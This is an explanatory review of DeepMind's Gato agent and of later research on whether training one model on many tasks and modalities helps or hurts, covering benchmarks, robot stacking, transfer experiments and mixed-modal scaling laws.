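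Gato's BabyAI result is strong even compared with specialist models. On the hardest level it scored 75%, while two earlier models trained only on that level, with a million demonstrations, scored 77% and 90%. On Meta-World, Gato was competent on nearly every task but rarely excellent. It scored above 50% on 44 of the 45 tasks and above 80% on 35, but above 90% on only three.

Both DM Control Suite rows involve moving simulated bodies, but Gato scored 64% when it received the state of the body as numbers and 26% when it had to work from images. A shortage of recordings is unlikely to be the reason, since the image version had more (485,000 against 395,000). Gato can also do well with images, since DM Lab consists of them and is among its best domains. Perhaps working out the exact angle of a joint from a small picture is harder than recognising a corridor.

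How good Gato's Atari results look depends on who it is compared with. Its expert-normalised score averaged 31%, but it equalled or beat the average human score in 23 of the 51 games, including Pong but not Breakout, and more than doubled it in 11. Both results are possible because the Atari specialists were often far better than people. If random play earns 100 points in a game, an average person 2,100 and the specialist 10,100, a model that earns 3,100 beats the person but has an expert-normalised score of only 30%. Limited capacity or interference between tasks may also have held Gato back, since a version trained only on Atari reached human level in 44 games.

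### "Over 450 out of 604 tasks"

Gato became known for a single sentence in the paper, which states that it performed over 450 of 604 tasks at more than half of the expert score. Some journalists reported a much stronger claim. Malay Mail (2022) wrote that, according to DeepMind, Gato could outperform human experts in 450 tasks, and ActuIA also wrote that it did better than human experts in 450. Later in the same article, Malay Mail wrote instead that Gato beat an expert more than half of the time. The Decoder was much closer, reporting about 50% of an expert's performance on more than 450 tasks, and *One Model, Hundreds of Tasks* gave the threshold correctly.

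The stronger claim contains two mistakes. The threshold was halfway between random and expert performance, so Gato could pass it while doing much worse than the expert. The experts were also AI systems, which were usually better than people in Atari but may have been worse in other domains.

The total of 604 tasks is also questionable, because it probably combines Gato's 596 control tasks, one of them on the real robot, with its eight text and image datasets. Those datasets have no expert score, so they could not have passed the threshold. The error hardly affects the result, since 450 is 76% of the 595 simulated tasks and 74.5% of 604.

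The definition of a task matters more to the number of successes. DM Lab supplies 254 of the 596 control tasks, or 43%, while Sokoban counts as one task and all the classic Atari games together count as 51. All 46 BabyAI levels and 44 of the Meta-World tasks passed the threshold. If every DM Lab task did too, these three domains account for 344 of the roughly 450 successes, or about three quarters. Dividing the mazes into more tasks could raise the total without improving the model.

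One way to reduce this effect is to count each domain equally, as Reed and colleagues did when they compared three sizes of the model. Gato's average score is 76% when every task in the table counts equally, but 65% when every domain does. The claim about half the expert score still largely holds under this weighting, because ten of the twelve domains average more than 50%, though only four reach 80%.

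Another problem is that, according to the Gato paper, the DM Lab recordings came from one agent that had trained on only 18 tasks and then played all the others without further training. Gato's scores are percentages of that agent's performance, which may have been mediocre on many tasks. A score of 91% therefore shows that Gato copied the agent closely, but is little evidence of how well either could navigate a maze. Since DM Lab makes up so much of the total, the famous figure is better evidence of accurate imitation than of skill.

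### Stacking blocks with a real arm

The robot had to pick up a red block and put it on a blue one within 20 seconds, ignoring a green block. It received images from two cameras and the positions of its own joints, but no direct information about where the blocks were. The blocks had irregular shapes, and Reed and colleagues kept five sets of three shapes out of the training data for testing. Gato attempted the task 200 times with each set. The table compares its success rates with those of BC-IMP, a published specialist model that also learned stacking by imitation.

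| Blocks | Gato (%) | BC-IMP (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Set 1 | 24.5 | 23.0 |
| Set 2 | 33.0 | 39.3 |
| Set 3 | 50.5 | 39.3 |
| Set 4 | 76.5 | 77.5 |
| Set 5 | 66.5 | 66.0 |
| Average | 50.2 | 49.0 |

The difference between the averages is too small to mean much, but the specialist had no visible advantage, even though stacking on the real robot made up only 1.33% of Gato's training mixture. The shapes were also new, so this is a modest case of generalisation. In a second test, the training data included the test shapes, and the results were again close (75.6% against 74.6%). However, that test used an earlier version of Gato's architecture, so it adds no evidence about the final model.

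Reed and colleagues also changed the goal to stacking the blue block on the green one. Every stacking recording in Gato's original training had shown red on blue. The researchers recorded 500 demonstrations of the new task in 2 hours and 45 minutes, then fine-tuned Gato on them and some simulated examples. Gato then succeeded 60% of the time. A model trained from scratch on the blue-on-green data succeeded once in 200 attempts, although it often moved to the blue block and sometimes picked it up.

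Such a large difference shows that Gato had learned something it could reuse. But the new task was almost the same as an old one, with the same arm, table and kind of movement. The earlier training on stacking could explain the whole gain, without Atari or captioning contributing anything.

### Weak conversation and a small budget

Gato was much worse at producing text than at control tasks. Reed and colleagues showed its captions for several images without selecting the best ones. Some were accurate, but one read "Man biting a kite while standing on a construction site". They chose the sample conversations by hand, but still describe Gato's replies as usually relevant but often superficial or false. In one conversation, reported by Malay Mail, Gato gave Marseille as the capital of France.

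These failures are easy to misread as a sign that control and language do not mix, because Gato saw so little text. Its training took a million steps, each with 512 sequences of 1,024 tokens:

1,000,000 × 512 × 1,024 ≈ 5.2 × 10¹¹ tokens

Plain text made up 6.7% of Gato's training mixture, or about 35 billion tokens. GPT-3 was trained on 300 billion tokens of text, nearly nine times as many. Gato also got some text from captions and web pages with pictures.

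A common estimate of the compute needed to train a transformer is six operations for each weight and each token. Two of these are the multiplication and addition that produce the output, and the other four go into working out how to adjust the weight. For Gato this gives:

6 × (1.18 × 10⁹) × (5.2 × 10¹¹) ≈ 3.7 × 10²¹ operations

The same formula gives 3.2 × 10²³ operations for GPT-3, about 85 times Gato's total. Gato's training on plain text accounts for only about 2.5 × 10²⁰, less than a thousandth of GPT-3's total. Gato was also smaller than GPT-2, whose results had been mostly poor. Gato's poor conversation is roughly what one would expect from a small text model trained with so little compute, even if it had never been trained to control a robot arm.

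Training also covered the data for different control tasks unevenly. Classic Atari games made up 9.5% of the mixture but had only 1.26 billion tokens of recordings, so Gato must have gone through them about 40 times. DM Lab had nearly the same share but 194 billion tokens, of which training covered only about a quarter. Gato trained on half a trillion tokens in total, but some domains supplied very little distinct experience.

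### Short memory and new environments

A window of 1,024 tokens is short for a model that receives images. At full resolution, the stacking robot's two cameras together produce 128 squares per step, each of which takes one token. Eight steps, or 0.4 seconds at 20 steps a second, would fill the window. A whole 20-second demonstration would need more than 50,000 tokens.

This restricts what a prompt can do. A fragment of a demonstration may be enough to show which of several familiar tasks the model should perform, but there is little room to explain an unfamiliar one. Reed and colleagues saw no clear gain from prompting in new environments, and used fine-tuning for new tasks instead. It was unclear whether GPT-3 was learning a task from its prompt or recognising one it already knew, but the evidence favours recognition in Gato's case.

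More recently, Gallouédec and colleagues worked on the memory problem in JAT. They used just two vectors for each step, one for the observation and one for the action, so JAT's window covers 19 times as many steps of an Atari game as Gato's. But the longer memory was evidently not enough. Sridhar, Dutta and colleagues (2024) report in *REGENT* that JAT also fails to generalise to unseen environments, and barely improves after fine-tuning on a few demonstrations.

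Sridhar and colleagues first tested a simple program that searches a few demonstrations of a new game for the moment most similar to the current one and repeats the action taken there. The program has no trained policy and learns nothing from other games, yet it matched or outperformed the leading generalist agents in new environments. If looking up the nearest example works as well as a generalist agent, the agent's training on dozens of other games has contributed very little to its performance on the new one.

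They then combined this program with a transformer to make REGENT. For each decision, the transformer receives the 19 most similar recorded moments. The final choice mixes the copied action with the transformer's own, and the weight on the copied action is

weight = e^(−10d)

where d is the distance to the nearest recorded moment, on a scale from 0 to 1. At a distance of 0 the system simply copies. At 0.1 the copied action gets a weight of 37%, and at 0.5 less than 1%. REGENT has 139 million weights, about an eighth of Gato's number, and it outperformed JAT in unseen environments even after JAT had been fine-tuned on demonstrations from them. (DeepMind kept Gato closed, so JAT is the nearest available substitute.)

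REGENT's results weaken the explanation that Gato was merely too small to handle new tasks. They don't show that scale is useless, since nobody in this comparison trained a control model anywhere near the size of GPT-3. REGENT also still needs expert demonstrations of each new game, and the form of the observations and actions has to be known in advance.

### The shortage of recorded actions

Reed and colleagues also describe the supply of data as a limit. The web had large amounts of text and captioned pictures, but no comparable collection of control data. A video of someone playing a game usually doesn't record which buttons the player pressed, and Gato's loss is calculated from such actions. DeepMind could generate the missing data by running its own specialist agents, but only for tasks it had already solved.

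In *NitroGen*, Magne, Awadalla and colleagues (2026) extracted players' actions automatically from public videos, which gave them 40,000 hours of play from more than 1,000 games without training a specialist for any of them. They then trained a model by behaviour cloning, as Reed and colleagues had. On unseen games, where Gato's prompts had made no clear difference, the new model's success rate was up to 52% higher than that of models trained from scratch. The increase is relative, so a 25% success rate would rise to 38% at best.

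ByteDance's *Game-TARS* (2025) is closer to Gato in scale, with over 500 billion training tokens. It uses a keyboard and mouse instead of separate controls for each environment, so an action means the same thing in every game. *Game-TARS* reports about twice the success rate of the previous best model on open-ended Minecraft tasks, and results close to those of human beginners in unfamiliar 3D browser games. It also beat GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4 Sonnet in first-person shooters, though those models were far more general and not built mainly to play games.

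## Joint training compared with separate training

Gato's scores show that one small model can roughly imitate hundreds of players, but not whether learning to caption photographs or stack blocks made it better or worse at Atari. To find that out, researchers have to train a second model without the other tasks and compare the two.

### How the comparison works

Suppose a laboratory wants to know whether task B helps with task A. It trains one model on A alone and another, with the same architecture and number of weights, on A and B together. It then tests both on A:

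transfer from B to A = score on A after training on A and B − score on A after training on A alone

A result above zero is positive transfer, and a result below zero is interference. Two runs of the same training setup differ a little by chance, so a careful laboratory trains each model several times.

The formula doesn't specify how long to train. Suppose each task has 100,000 examples. If the joint model trains on all 200,000, it sees as many examples of A as the model trained only on A, so the comparison shows the effect of adding B. If each model can process only 100,000 examples in total, the joint model sees half as many examples of A and can score lower on A even if training on B helped. Equal compute per task is therefore the better test of whether tasks help each other, while equal total compute is useful for deciding how to use a fixed budget. With hundreds of tasks, the two comparisons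 can give opposite results.

The comparison also depends on which tasks the score covers. If a specialist in task A scores 80 on A and 20 on B, a specialist in B does the reverse, and a joint model scores 75 on both, then the joint model has a higher average than either specialist (75 against 50) but does worse than each on its own task. A paper could truthfully report this result as a success for joint training or as interference between tasks.

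Kaiser and colleagues made an early comparison of joint and separate training with MultiModel. Tasks with little data gained most from joint training, and tasks with plenty of data lost only a little, if anything. Even training on ImageNet photographs slightly improved sentence parsing.

### Gato's four held-out tasks

Reed and colleagues kept four control tasks out of training to see which data would help a model learn them later. To save compute, they used a network with 364 million weights, less than a third of Gato's size. They trained one version on all of Gato's data, one only on data from the same domain as the held-out task, and one only on images and text. They then fine-tuned each version on between 1 and 1,000 demonstrations of the held-out task, and did the same with an untrained network.

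| Held-out task | What the model has to do | All data, compared with same domain only | Images and text only, compared with no earlier training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cartpole (DM Control Suite) | Swing a pole upright by moving a cart | Better | No benefit |
| Assembly (Meta-World) | Fit parts together with a simulated arm | Slightly better | Worse |
| Order of apples (DM Lab) | Collect green apples, then a gold one, in a 3D world | No visible difference | Better |
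| Boxing (Atari) | Outbox an opponent | No benefit from either | Worse |

Cartpole and assembly offer the best evidence of positive transfer between domains. Training on images and text didn't help with cartpole and hurt performance on assembly, so the advantage of the full mixture very probably came from other control tasks. This is plausible because several of Gato's domains use the same physics simulator, MuJoCo, and a model that has learned how one simulated limb responds to a push can learn about another more quickly.

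On the DM Lab task, training on other DM Lab tasks brought the model so close to the maximum reward of 19 that the experiment could not have detected a further gain. The benefit from images and text is more informative. Reed and colleagues suggest that DM Lab's scenes, though simulated, look natural enough for training on photographs to carry over.

In boxing, the untrained network seemed to do better than every pretrained version, including the one trained on other Atari games. Reed and colleagues point to the game's unusual appearance, and cite 2016 research that found transfer between Atari games difficult because their visuals, controls and strategies differ so much. Those differences explain why training on other games would not help, but they don't fully explain why it did harm, unless it left the network with weights that were a worse starting point for learning to box than random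 ones.

Four tasks is a very small sample, and the rest of each task's domain stayed in the training data. The scores are also somewhat inflated, because the team tested each model every 100 steps during fine-tuning and reported the highest smoothed result, which can benefit from chance fluctuations. The team did not report whether every version trained for equally long. If they did, the Meta-World version saw about eleven times as much Meta-World data as the version trained on everything, since Meta-World made up 9% of the full mixture. That would make the full mixture's small lead on assembly more impressive.

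### Atari: 44 games against 23

At Gato's full size, however, training on Atari alone produced better Atari results than joint training. A network with the same 1.18 billion weights, trained only on the 51 classic Atari games, beat the average human in 44 of them, while Gato did so in 23. The Atari-only model fell short only in the seven games where the specialists that generated its training data were also below the human average.

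One possible explanation is that Gato was too small. It used the same weights for Atari games, mazes, robot arms and English, which left less capacity for each. Reed and colleagues favour this explanation and expect a larger Gato to do better.

Another possible explanation is that the tasks interfere with each other. Training on one task may push a weight up while training on another pushes it down, so the network ends up with a compromise that suits neither task. More weights might make such conflicts rarer but may not eliminate them.

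Gato may also have had too little training on Atari. Classic Atari games supplied 9.5% of its training sequences, compared with all of them for the Atari-only model. The 9.5% figure overstates Atari's influence because Gato's loss ignores images. Each step of an Atari game adds only one token to the loss, the button press, however many image patches the screen takes up, whereas every token in a passage of text counts. Text therefore contributed far more terms to the total loss than its share of the training mixture suggests.

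To separate these explanations, a laboratory could train joint and Atari-only models at several sizes, giving every model the same number of passes through the Atari recordings. If the gap closed as the models grew, lack of capacity would be the likely cause. If it persisted in models large enough to fit all their training data, interference would be more likely. If it vanished at Gato's size once the number of passes was equal, neither explanation would be needed. Reed and colleagues trained joint models at three sizes but an Atari-only model at just one, so their results cover only part of this comparison.

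Gato's developers also trained a network of 79 million weights on Meta-World alone. It succeeded 96.6% of the time across 50 tasks, which shows how small a competent single-domain model can be. This success rate isn't comparable with Gato's 87% on Meta-World, which is a percentage of expert performance on a slightly different version of the tasks.

### Interference from the size of rewards

Before Gato, DeepMind had seen interference between Atari games in agents that learned by trial and error. Winning a point in Pong gives a reward of 1, while in some games a single reward can be worth hundreds. Larger rewards cause larger adjustments to the network, so a few high-scoring games can dominate its training. Clipping every reward to between −1 and 1 helps, but games with frequent rewards often still outweigh games with rare ones.

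PopArt, a method that DeepMind researchers applied to this problem in 2018, puts the games on a common scale. The network learns to predict how much reward will follow from a given situation, and PopArt adjusts each game's target:

adjusted target = (future reward − that game's average) / that game's spread

PopArt updates its estimates of the average and spread of each game's returns as the agent improves, and rescales the network's last layer to match so that the predictions do not change suddenly. With PopArt, one network trained on 57 Atari games exceeded median human performance, which the same agent had not done without it.

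Interference can therefore come from how the training procedure weights tasks, as well as from conflicts between what they require. Much of the interference here came from weighting, and better weighting reduced it without a larger network. Gato learned by imitation, so differences in reward cannot have distorted its training this way, but its uneven counting of tokens could have had a similar effect.

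### Robots and pooled data

Gato's most striking comparison was on a real robot, where it learned to stack a blue object on a green one with 60% success, against 0.5% for a network trained from scratch. Gato's earlier training on stacking could account for the whole gap, so the result doesn't show whether its 594 other control tasks helped. Reed and colleagues also do not give the baseline's size.

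Reed and colleagues tested the value of stacking practice in simulation, using the usual red-on-blue task and the 364-million-weight network. The version trained only on stacking did best overall. A version trained only on the DM Control Suite also beat the version trained on everything, both before any fine-tuning and after a great deal of it. They take this as a sign that Gato may not have been using what it learned from text when it adapted to the robot. The 60% result is very likely due much more to earlier training on stacking than to training on Atari or captions.

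Later work on robots reported clearer benefits from joint training. PaLM-E, which Google presented in 2023, connected the language model PaLM to images and robot data, and wrote plans for a robot to carry out. In three robot settings, training on the full mixture of robot, image and text data gave better results than training on that setting's data alone. Training on images and robot data reduced the 12-billion-parameter version's performance on text-generation tests by about 87%, compared with about 4% for the 562-billion-parameter version.

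Open X-Embodiment, also from 2023, pooled recordings of 22 kinds of robot from many laboratories. A small model trained on the pooled data succeeded about 50% more often than the methods that laboratories with little data had developed for their own robots. For laboratories with large datasets, the same small model did no better than one trained on their data alone, but a much larger model, already trained on web images and text, did benefit from the pooled data. The capacity explanation predicts the same pattern for Gato.

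In 2025 the company Physical Intelligence reported similar tests with π0.5, a model for household robots. Removing recordings of other kinds of robot from the training data clearly lowered its success at chores in unfamiliar rooms. Removing web data made little difference to those chores, but it made the robot worse at finding kinds of object missing from its robot recordings.

In all three projects, the joint model learned from more data in total than the separately trained models. The results show that laboratories should pool data when they can get it, but not that an hour of another laboratory's recordings helps as much as another hour of their own. The difference may hardly matter to a laboratory with one robot and a few hundred demonstrations, since other laboratories' recordings are free and its own are slow to make.

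### One world model for 26 games

*Probing the Impact of Scale on Data-Efficient, Generalist Transformer World Models* (Kim, 2026) tests the effect of model size more directly, using Atari games. Kim trained transformers as world models, which predict what a game will do next instead of choosing actions. One network compresses each screen to 512 numbers, and the transformer predicts the next screen's 512 numbers from earlier screens, actions and rewards.

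Each of 26 games supplied 100,000 recorded steps, about two hours of play. Kim trained a separate transformer for each game and one joint transformer for all 26. Every game contributed the same amount of data in both cases, so the joint model had 26 times as much in total. (Even the separate models were not wholly separate, because they all used the same image-compressing network, which had trained on every game.)

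At an equal size of 24 layers, the specialists predicted better in all four games that Kim shows. But that size put the joint model at a disadvantage. Judging by the sizes Kim gives, such a network has about 75 million weights, or fewer than 3 million per game. A wider joint network, with roughly 100 million, was still too small to fit its training data. The equal-size comparison is therefore better evidence of limited capacity than of conflict between games. Kim nevertheless concludes that larger joint models had not definitively overcome the interference, since the specialists still had the lowest losses.

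Growth affected the separate and joint models differently. Kim increased the separate models from 2 layers to 96, or from about 6 million weights to 300 million, and measured the loss on recordings kept out of training:

- In 12 games, including Assault, larger models predicted better throughout.
- In 6 games, including Freeway, small models already did as well as large ones.
- In 6 games, including Amidar and Breakout, the loss eventually rose with size. The large models were learning accidents of the recordings instead of the rules of the game.
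- In Pong and Qbert, growth helped, then hurt, then helped again.

In contrast, once the joint model was large enough to fit its training data almost perfectly, making it larger either lowered the loss or left it unchanged in all 26 games. Kim's explanation is that training on varied games protects the model from overfitting to any one of them, because a shortcut that happens to work in one game's recordings is less likely to suit weights shared with the others.

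A less interesting explanation is that the joint model may not have grown large enough to overfit. The largest version had about 1.2 billion weights, or 46 million per game. The separate models for Amidar did best at 8 to 12 layers, roughly 25 to 38 million weights, and got worse as they grew to 24 layers, roughly 75 million. Also, only three sizes of the joint model were past the point of fitting the training data, so the claim that it was "never harmed by growth" rests on two increases in size.

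Kim ran a small additional experiment that helps separate the effect of variety from that of the amount of data. Kim held the total at 100,000 steps and compared Amidar alone with an equal mix of Amidar and another game. With Amidar alone, the loss rose between 12 and 24 layers. With Assault in the mix, Amidar's loss kept falling up to 48 layers and rose only at 96. Adding Gopher, another game on which large models overfit, delayed the rise much less. Variety can therefore postpone overfitting without extra data, but the effect depends on which game is added, and a joint model can still be too large.

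Lower loss generally led to better play. Kim trained players entirely inside the best separate world models and then tested them in the real games, where the median player got 77% of the way from random to expert performance. Nobody has yet shown the same for the joint model, because Kim trained no players inside it.

### Mixed training in Vero

Gato and Kim's world models began with random weights. Many laboratories now start with a model already trained on a vast amount of text and images, and train it further on several tasks. In that case, joint training can also keep the model from losing abilities it had before.

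In *Vero*, Sarch, Cai and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train openly available vision-language models, which take images and text and answer in text. They sorted 600,000 questions about images into six equal categories, including science and mathematics (STEM), charts, spatial reasoning and captioning. They trained some copies of a model on 100,000 questions from a single category each, and another copy on 100,000 questions drawn from all six. The mixed copy therefore saw about a sixth as many questions from each category as a copy trained on that category alone. The table shows the change in score, in points, relative to the model before this training.

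| Training data | Tested on | Qwen2.5-VL | Qwen3-VL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any one category except captioning | Captioning and following instructions | −15.8 to −35.5 | −6.9 to −13.9 |
| Spatial reasoning only | STEM | +3.5 | +6.6 |
| All six categories, 100,000 questions in total | Each of the six | +0.3 to +4.2 | +1.9 to +5.2 |

Training on one category often reduced performance on others, but the same amount of training on a mix of categories eliminated these losses. Training on all 600,000 questions increased the gains. This comparison isn't quite a test of positive transfer, because the mixed model was trained on all six categories and each single-category model on only one. The improvement in STEM after training only on spatial questions is cleaner evidence, because those models had not been trained on any STEM questions at this stage.

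The large losses in captioning came from a shift to terse answers. When Sarch and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL on the five other categories in a format common in earlier work, it began to answer everything tersely, and its captioning score fell from 64.8 to 26.8. Better instructions about the format raised the score to 47.7, and adding captioning questions, graded by another language model, raised it to 70.6. Some of the apparent interference is therefore a change in answer style, and the model may still be able to describe images in full.

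Training on different categories of question produces quite different reasoning habits. Qwen3-VL wrote nearly 2,000 words of reasoning per answer after training on spatial questions, but about 76 after training on questions about knowledge and recognition. Neither length suits all six categories, and nothing in training on one category preserves the length that suits another.

As with PopArt, whether training on a mixture of tasks helped also depended on the training signal. Sarch and colleagues used different checks for different kinds of answers, such as comparing numbers or measuring how well a box fits around an object. With these checks, the mixed model's average score rose from 52.4 to 57.2. When they replaced them with one widely used checker for mathematical answers, the model averaged 51.8, slightly below where it started.

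They also left questions about knowledge and recognition out of the mixture, which comes closer to the ideal experiment. Without them, Qwen3-VL's gain on charts fell from 8.6 points to 6.4, and its gain in locating and counting objects fell from 5.6 to 4.7. Its gain on knowledge and recognition barely changed, from 1.8 to 1.9, and its STEM gain rose slightly. The omitted questions had apparently helped other categories more than their own, although small differences like these could easily change in another run.

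A model meant only for STEM would still have done slightly better with narrower training data. Qwen2.5-VL scored 47.0 and 46.2 on STEM after training on two narrower collections, and 45.3 after the same number of steps on Vero's broader mixture.

### The same environments in text and in images

Zhu, Jin and colleagues (August 2026) found in *Beyond Simply Environment Scaling* that joint models did clearly worse than specialists on the specialists' own tasks. They used environments where a model acts and sees the result, such as grid puzzles. They made two versions of the same set of environments, with identical rules and goals, one showing the situation as an image and the other describing it in text. For each version, they trained one specialist on each environment and one joint model on all of them.

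With text, the separate models averaged 70.4 and the joint model 69.5, a relative drop of 1.3%. With images, the average fell from 48.4 to 43.2, a drop of 10.7%. The rules were identical in the text and image versions, so something about learning from images, rather than conflict between the rules, made joint training harder.

Zhu and colleagues looked for the conflict in the gradients, the lists of adjustments that each environment asks for. If g₁ and g₂ are the gradients of two environments, a small training step of size η on the first changes the loss on the second by about

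−η × (g₁ · g₂)

where g₁ · g₂ multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results. If the sum is positive, practice in the first environment also lowers the loss in the second. If it is negative, practice in the first makes the second worse. With images, more pairs of environments had strongly negative values.

But the conflict may not explain all of the 10.7%. Zhu and colleagues used a common compute budget and acknowledge that they may not have trained enough on some environments. The lower scores on the image versions show that these were harder to learn, so too little training would probably have lowered their scores more than those of the text versions.

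They also asked whether more kinds of environment help when total compute stays fixed. From a pool of 200, they chose 30 that together covered a wide range of abilities, avoiding environments that duplicated each other or had conflicting gradients. The table shows how a model with 4 billion weights then performed in held-out environments. The multi-turn tasks, which require a series of actions, use a normalised score.

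| Training environments | Number | Single-turn success (%) | Multi-turn score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 13.8 | 9.5 |
| The whole pool | 200 | 17.6 | 8.3 |
| Random choice across categories | 30 | 17.9 | 7.1 |
| Chosen without checking for conflict | 34 | 18.5 | 6.8 |
| Chosen without checking for duplication | 41 | 18.6 | 11.0 |
| Chosen with both checks | 30 | 21.0 | 12.2 |

Training on the whole pool did no better than training on a random 30 environments on single-turn tasks, and both left the model worse at multi-turn tasks than it had been at the start. The advantage of the chosen 30 came from the particular combination, not from concentrating the budget on fewer environments, because the random 30 received just as much training per environment. The chosen 30 also beat the whole pool with a model twice the size, although Zhu and colleagues had selected them using the smaller model.

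These results are compatible with Vero's. Sarch and colleagues mainly showed that a specialist loses ability outside its category, while Zhu and colleagues showed that a joint model can perform worse than specialists in their own categories. Both findings can hold at once, as in the example of the joint model that scored 75 on two tasks.

### Does real-world data transfer better?

The failures in this record come mostly from games and puzzles, and many of the successes from photographs, documents and real robots. This suggests the hypothesis that varied data from the real world transfers well between tasks, while data generated by a program does not. All photographs show the same world, where objects fall, cast shadows and hide what is behind them, so learning to caption photographs of kitchens could help a robot find a cup. The rules of an Atari game are made up by its programmer, so knowing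 that dots are food in one game doesn't help in another where dots are bullets. A program can also produce a million screens that differ only in a few settings, and these contain much less variety than you would expect from their number.

The results from Boxing, PaLM-E and Open X-Embodiment fit the hypothesis, as do the specialists' lower losses in Kim's experiment. Gato's result on the DM Lab task fits particularly well, because web pictures and text helped with a simulated world that looked fairly natural.

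Cartpole and assembly are both simulated tasks, and both benefited from a training mixture in which nearly all the control data was also simulated. When used alone, the real-world part of that mixture, web text and images, gave no benefit on cartpole and hurt performance on assembly.

Vero also fits the hypothesis poorly. Its questions concern many photographs, charts and documents made by people, yet training on one category of question often worsened performance on the others. Varied data helped when it covered the tasks in the test, which is a weaker claim than saying that realistic data transfers by itself.

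The comparison by Zhu and colleagues is the most damaging to the hypothesis, because it holds the tasks fixed. A program generated both the text and image versions of the tasks, so the hypothesis gives no reason to expect a difference between them, but the penalty from mixing was about eight times as large with images as with text. A likely reason is that the text versions described every environment in words the model already knew, while the image versions required it to learn several unfamiliar ways of drawing a situation.

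Overlap between tasks explains these cases better than realism does. Cartpole and assembly involve similar physics to other control tasks, the text environments share a language, and Boxing shares little with anything else in Gato's data. If overlap is what matters, real-world data would often transfer well because its tasks tend to overlap, but simulated tasks could too if their designers gave them common physics, controls or descriptions. This explanation becomes circular if tasks are said to overlap only because they transferred. Zhu and colleagues partly avoid this by measuring gradient conflict before they choose the environments, and leaving out that check removed most of the benefit in held-out environments.

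The existing comparisons also confound the source of the data with the model's starting point. The clearest successes with real-world data mostly used large networks pretrained on web data, while Gato and Kim's world models were smaller and trained from scratch. A fair test would train one copy of a network on real robot data and another on the same amount of simulated robot data, with the same tasks and a similar range of objects. It would then measure how quickly each copy learned a new task on both a real robot and a simulated one, so that neither data source had the advantage of resembling the test.

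## Scaling laws for mixed modalities

Most comparisons of joint and separate training used only one or two sizes of model, so they don't show whether interference would persist in a much larger one. One way to predict this is to fit a scaling law to models of many sizes. Aghajanyan, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Mixed-Modal Language Models*, ran more than 250 experiments to find such a law for pairs of modalities. It predicts how large a model must be, and how much data it needs, before training on two modalities together helps rather than hurts.

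### The law for one modality

Branwen's formula predicted loss from compute alone. Aghajanyan and colleagues started from a formula that DeepMind researchers had introduced for text in 2022, which separates the model's size from the amount of data:

L(N, D) = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

L is the loss, N the number of weights and D the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain with unlimited weights and data, because nobody can predict every next word. The second term is the extra loss from a finite model, and the third is that from finite data. A and B set how large these terms are, while α and β set how quickly they shrink.

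To find the five constants, researchers train models of several sizes on several amounts of data and record the final losses. A program then adjusts the constants, starting from many different guesses, to fit the formula to those losses as closely as possible. Aghajanyan and colleagues used seven model sizes, from 8 million to 6.7 billion weights, and datasets of 5, 10 and 100 billion tokens. They measured the formula's errors in a way that keeps a few outlying runs from dominating the fit.

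For speech they found E = 3.02, A = 154.45, α = 0.31, B = 205.10 and β = 0.24. A model with 30 billion weights and 50 billion tokens of speech should therefore reach a loss of

3.02 + 0.09 + 0.55 = 3.66

Making this model larger without adding data could save at most 0.09. (The constants printed for text seem to be in different units or to contain a mistake. For the same size and data they give 17.6, but random guessing among the 65,536 tokens in the vocabulary would give a loss of only 11.1.)

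The team fitted the same formula to code, images, molecules written as strings of symbols, images with captions, and speech with transcripts. The exponents varied a lot. Halving the size term takes about 9 times as many weights for speech but about 200 times as many for images, where α is only 0.13.

### Adding a second modality

For a model trained on two modalities, i and j, with the same number of tokens from each, the law becomes:

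L(N, Dᵢ, Dⱼ) = [L(N, Dᵢ) + L(N, Dⱼ)] / 2 − C + A′ / N^α′ + B′ / (Dᵢ + Dⱼ)^β′

The first part is the average loss of two separate models with N weights each, each trained on the tokens of one modality. C is the synergy, the most that joint training can lower this average. The last two terms represent the competition between the modalities. One shrinks as the model grows and the other as the data grow, at rates set by α′ and β′ respectively. C and the primed constants are specific to each pair of modalities.

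The comparison is a fairly demanding test of the joint model. It is trained on as much data from each modality as the model trained on that modality alone, and it uses as much compute as the two separate models combined, but it has only half their total number of weights.

Joint training beats separate training when C is larger than the two competition terms. The competition barrier is where they are equal:

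C = A′ / N^α′ + B′ / D^β′

where D is now the total number of tokens. Many combinations of N and D satisfy this equation, so the barrier is a curve.

Aghajanyan and colleagues do not report the constants for any pair, so the following example uses invented values: C = 0.10, A′ = 10, B′ = 15, and 0.25 for both exponents.

| Weights | Tokens | Competition from size | Competition from data | Joint loss minus separate average |
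|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 million | 8.1 billion | 0.100 | 0.050 | +0.050 |
| 100 million | 129.6 billion | 0.100 | 0.025 | +0.025 |
| 1.6 billion | 8.1 billion | 0.050 | 0.050 | 0 |
| 25.6 billion | 129.6 billion | 0.025 | 0.025 | −0.050 |

With 100 million weights, the size term alone is as large as C, so no amount of data can get the model across the barrier. A laboratory that experimented only at this size would always find interference, even though the same constants predict a clear benefit from joint training at 25.6 billion weights.

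Calculus shows that a model crosses the curve with the least training compute, 6 × N × D, where α′ times the size term equals β′ times the data term. Since the invented exponents are equal, each term must be half of C, which gives 1.6 billion weights and 8.1 billion tokens. A model with 8.1 billion weights could cross with only 2.6 billion tokens, but would need about 60% more compute.

### The test with speech and text

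Aghajanyan and colleagues fitted the law to seven pairs of modalities, including speech with text, molecules with code, and captioned images with code, using models of up to 6.7 billion weights. For speech and text, the law predicted that reaching the point where joint training begins to help would take the least compute with a model of 28.35 billion weights, more than four times the largest in the fits, trained on 45.12 billion tokens.

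They then trained a model with 30 billion weights, the closest standard design, on 50 billion tokens. For comparison, they trained models of the same size on speech alone and on text alone, and did the same at 350 million and 2.7 billion weights. They report that the large joint model crossed the barrier and significantly outperformed the separate ones. (Their graph divides the separate models' average loss by the joint model's, so a value above 1 should mean success. The caption has it the other way round, which looks like a slip.)

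This is good evidence, because the prediction was made before the result and for a model much larger than those used in the fit. But it mostly confirms the direction of the effect, not the exact location of the barrier. If the barrier had actually been at 10 billion weights, the 30-billion-weight model would have passed the test just as well.

Training curves also suggest that competition between modalities is weaker in larger models. In one joint run with 2.7 billion parameters, the speech loss stopped falling for about 15,000 steps, or roughly 15 billion tokens, while the average loss over both modalities kept falling. Such pauses were rarer in larger models.

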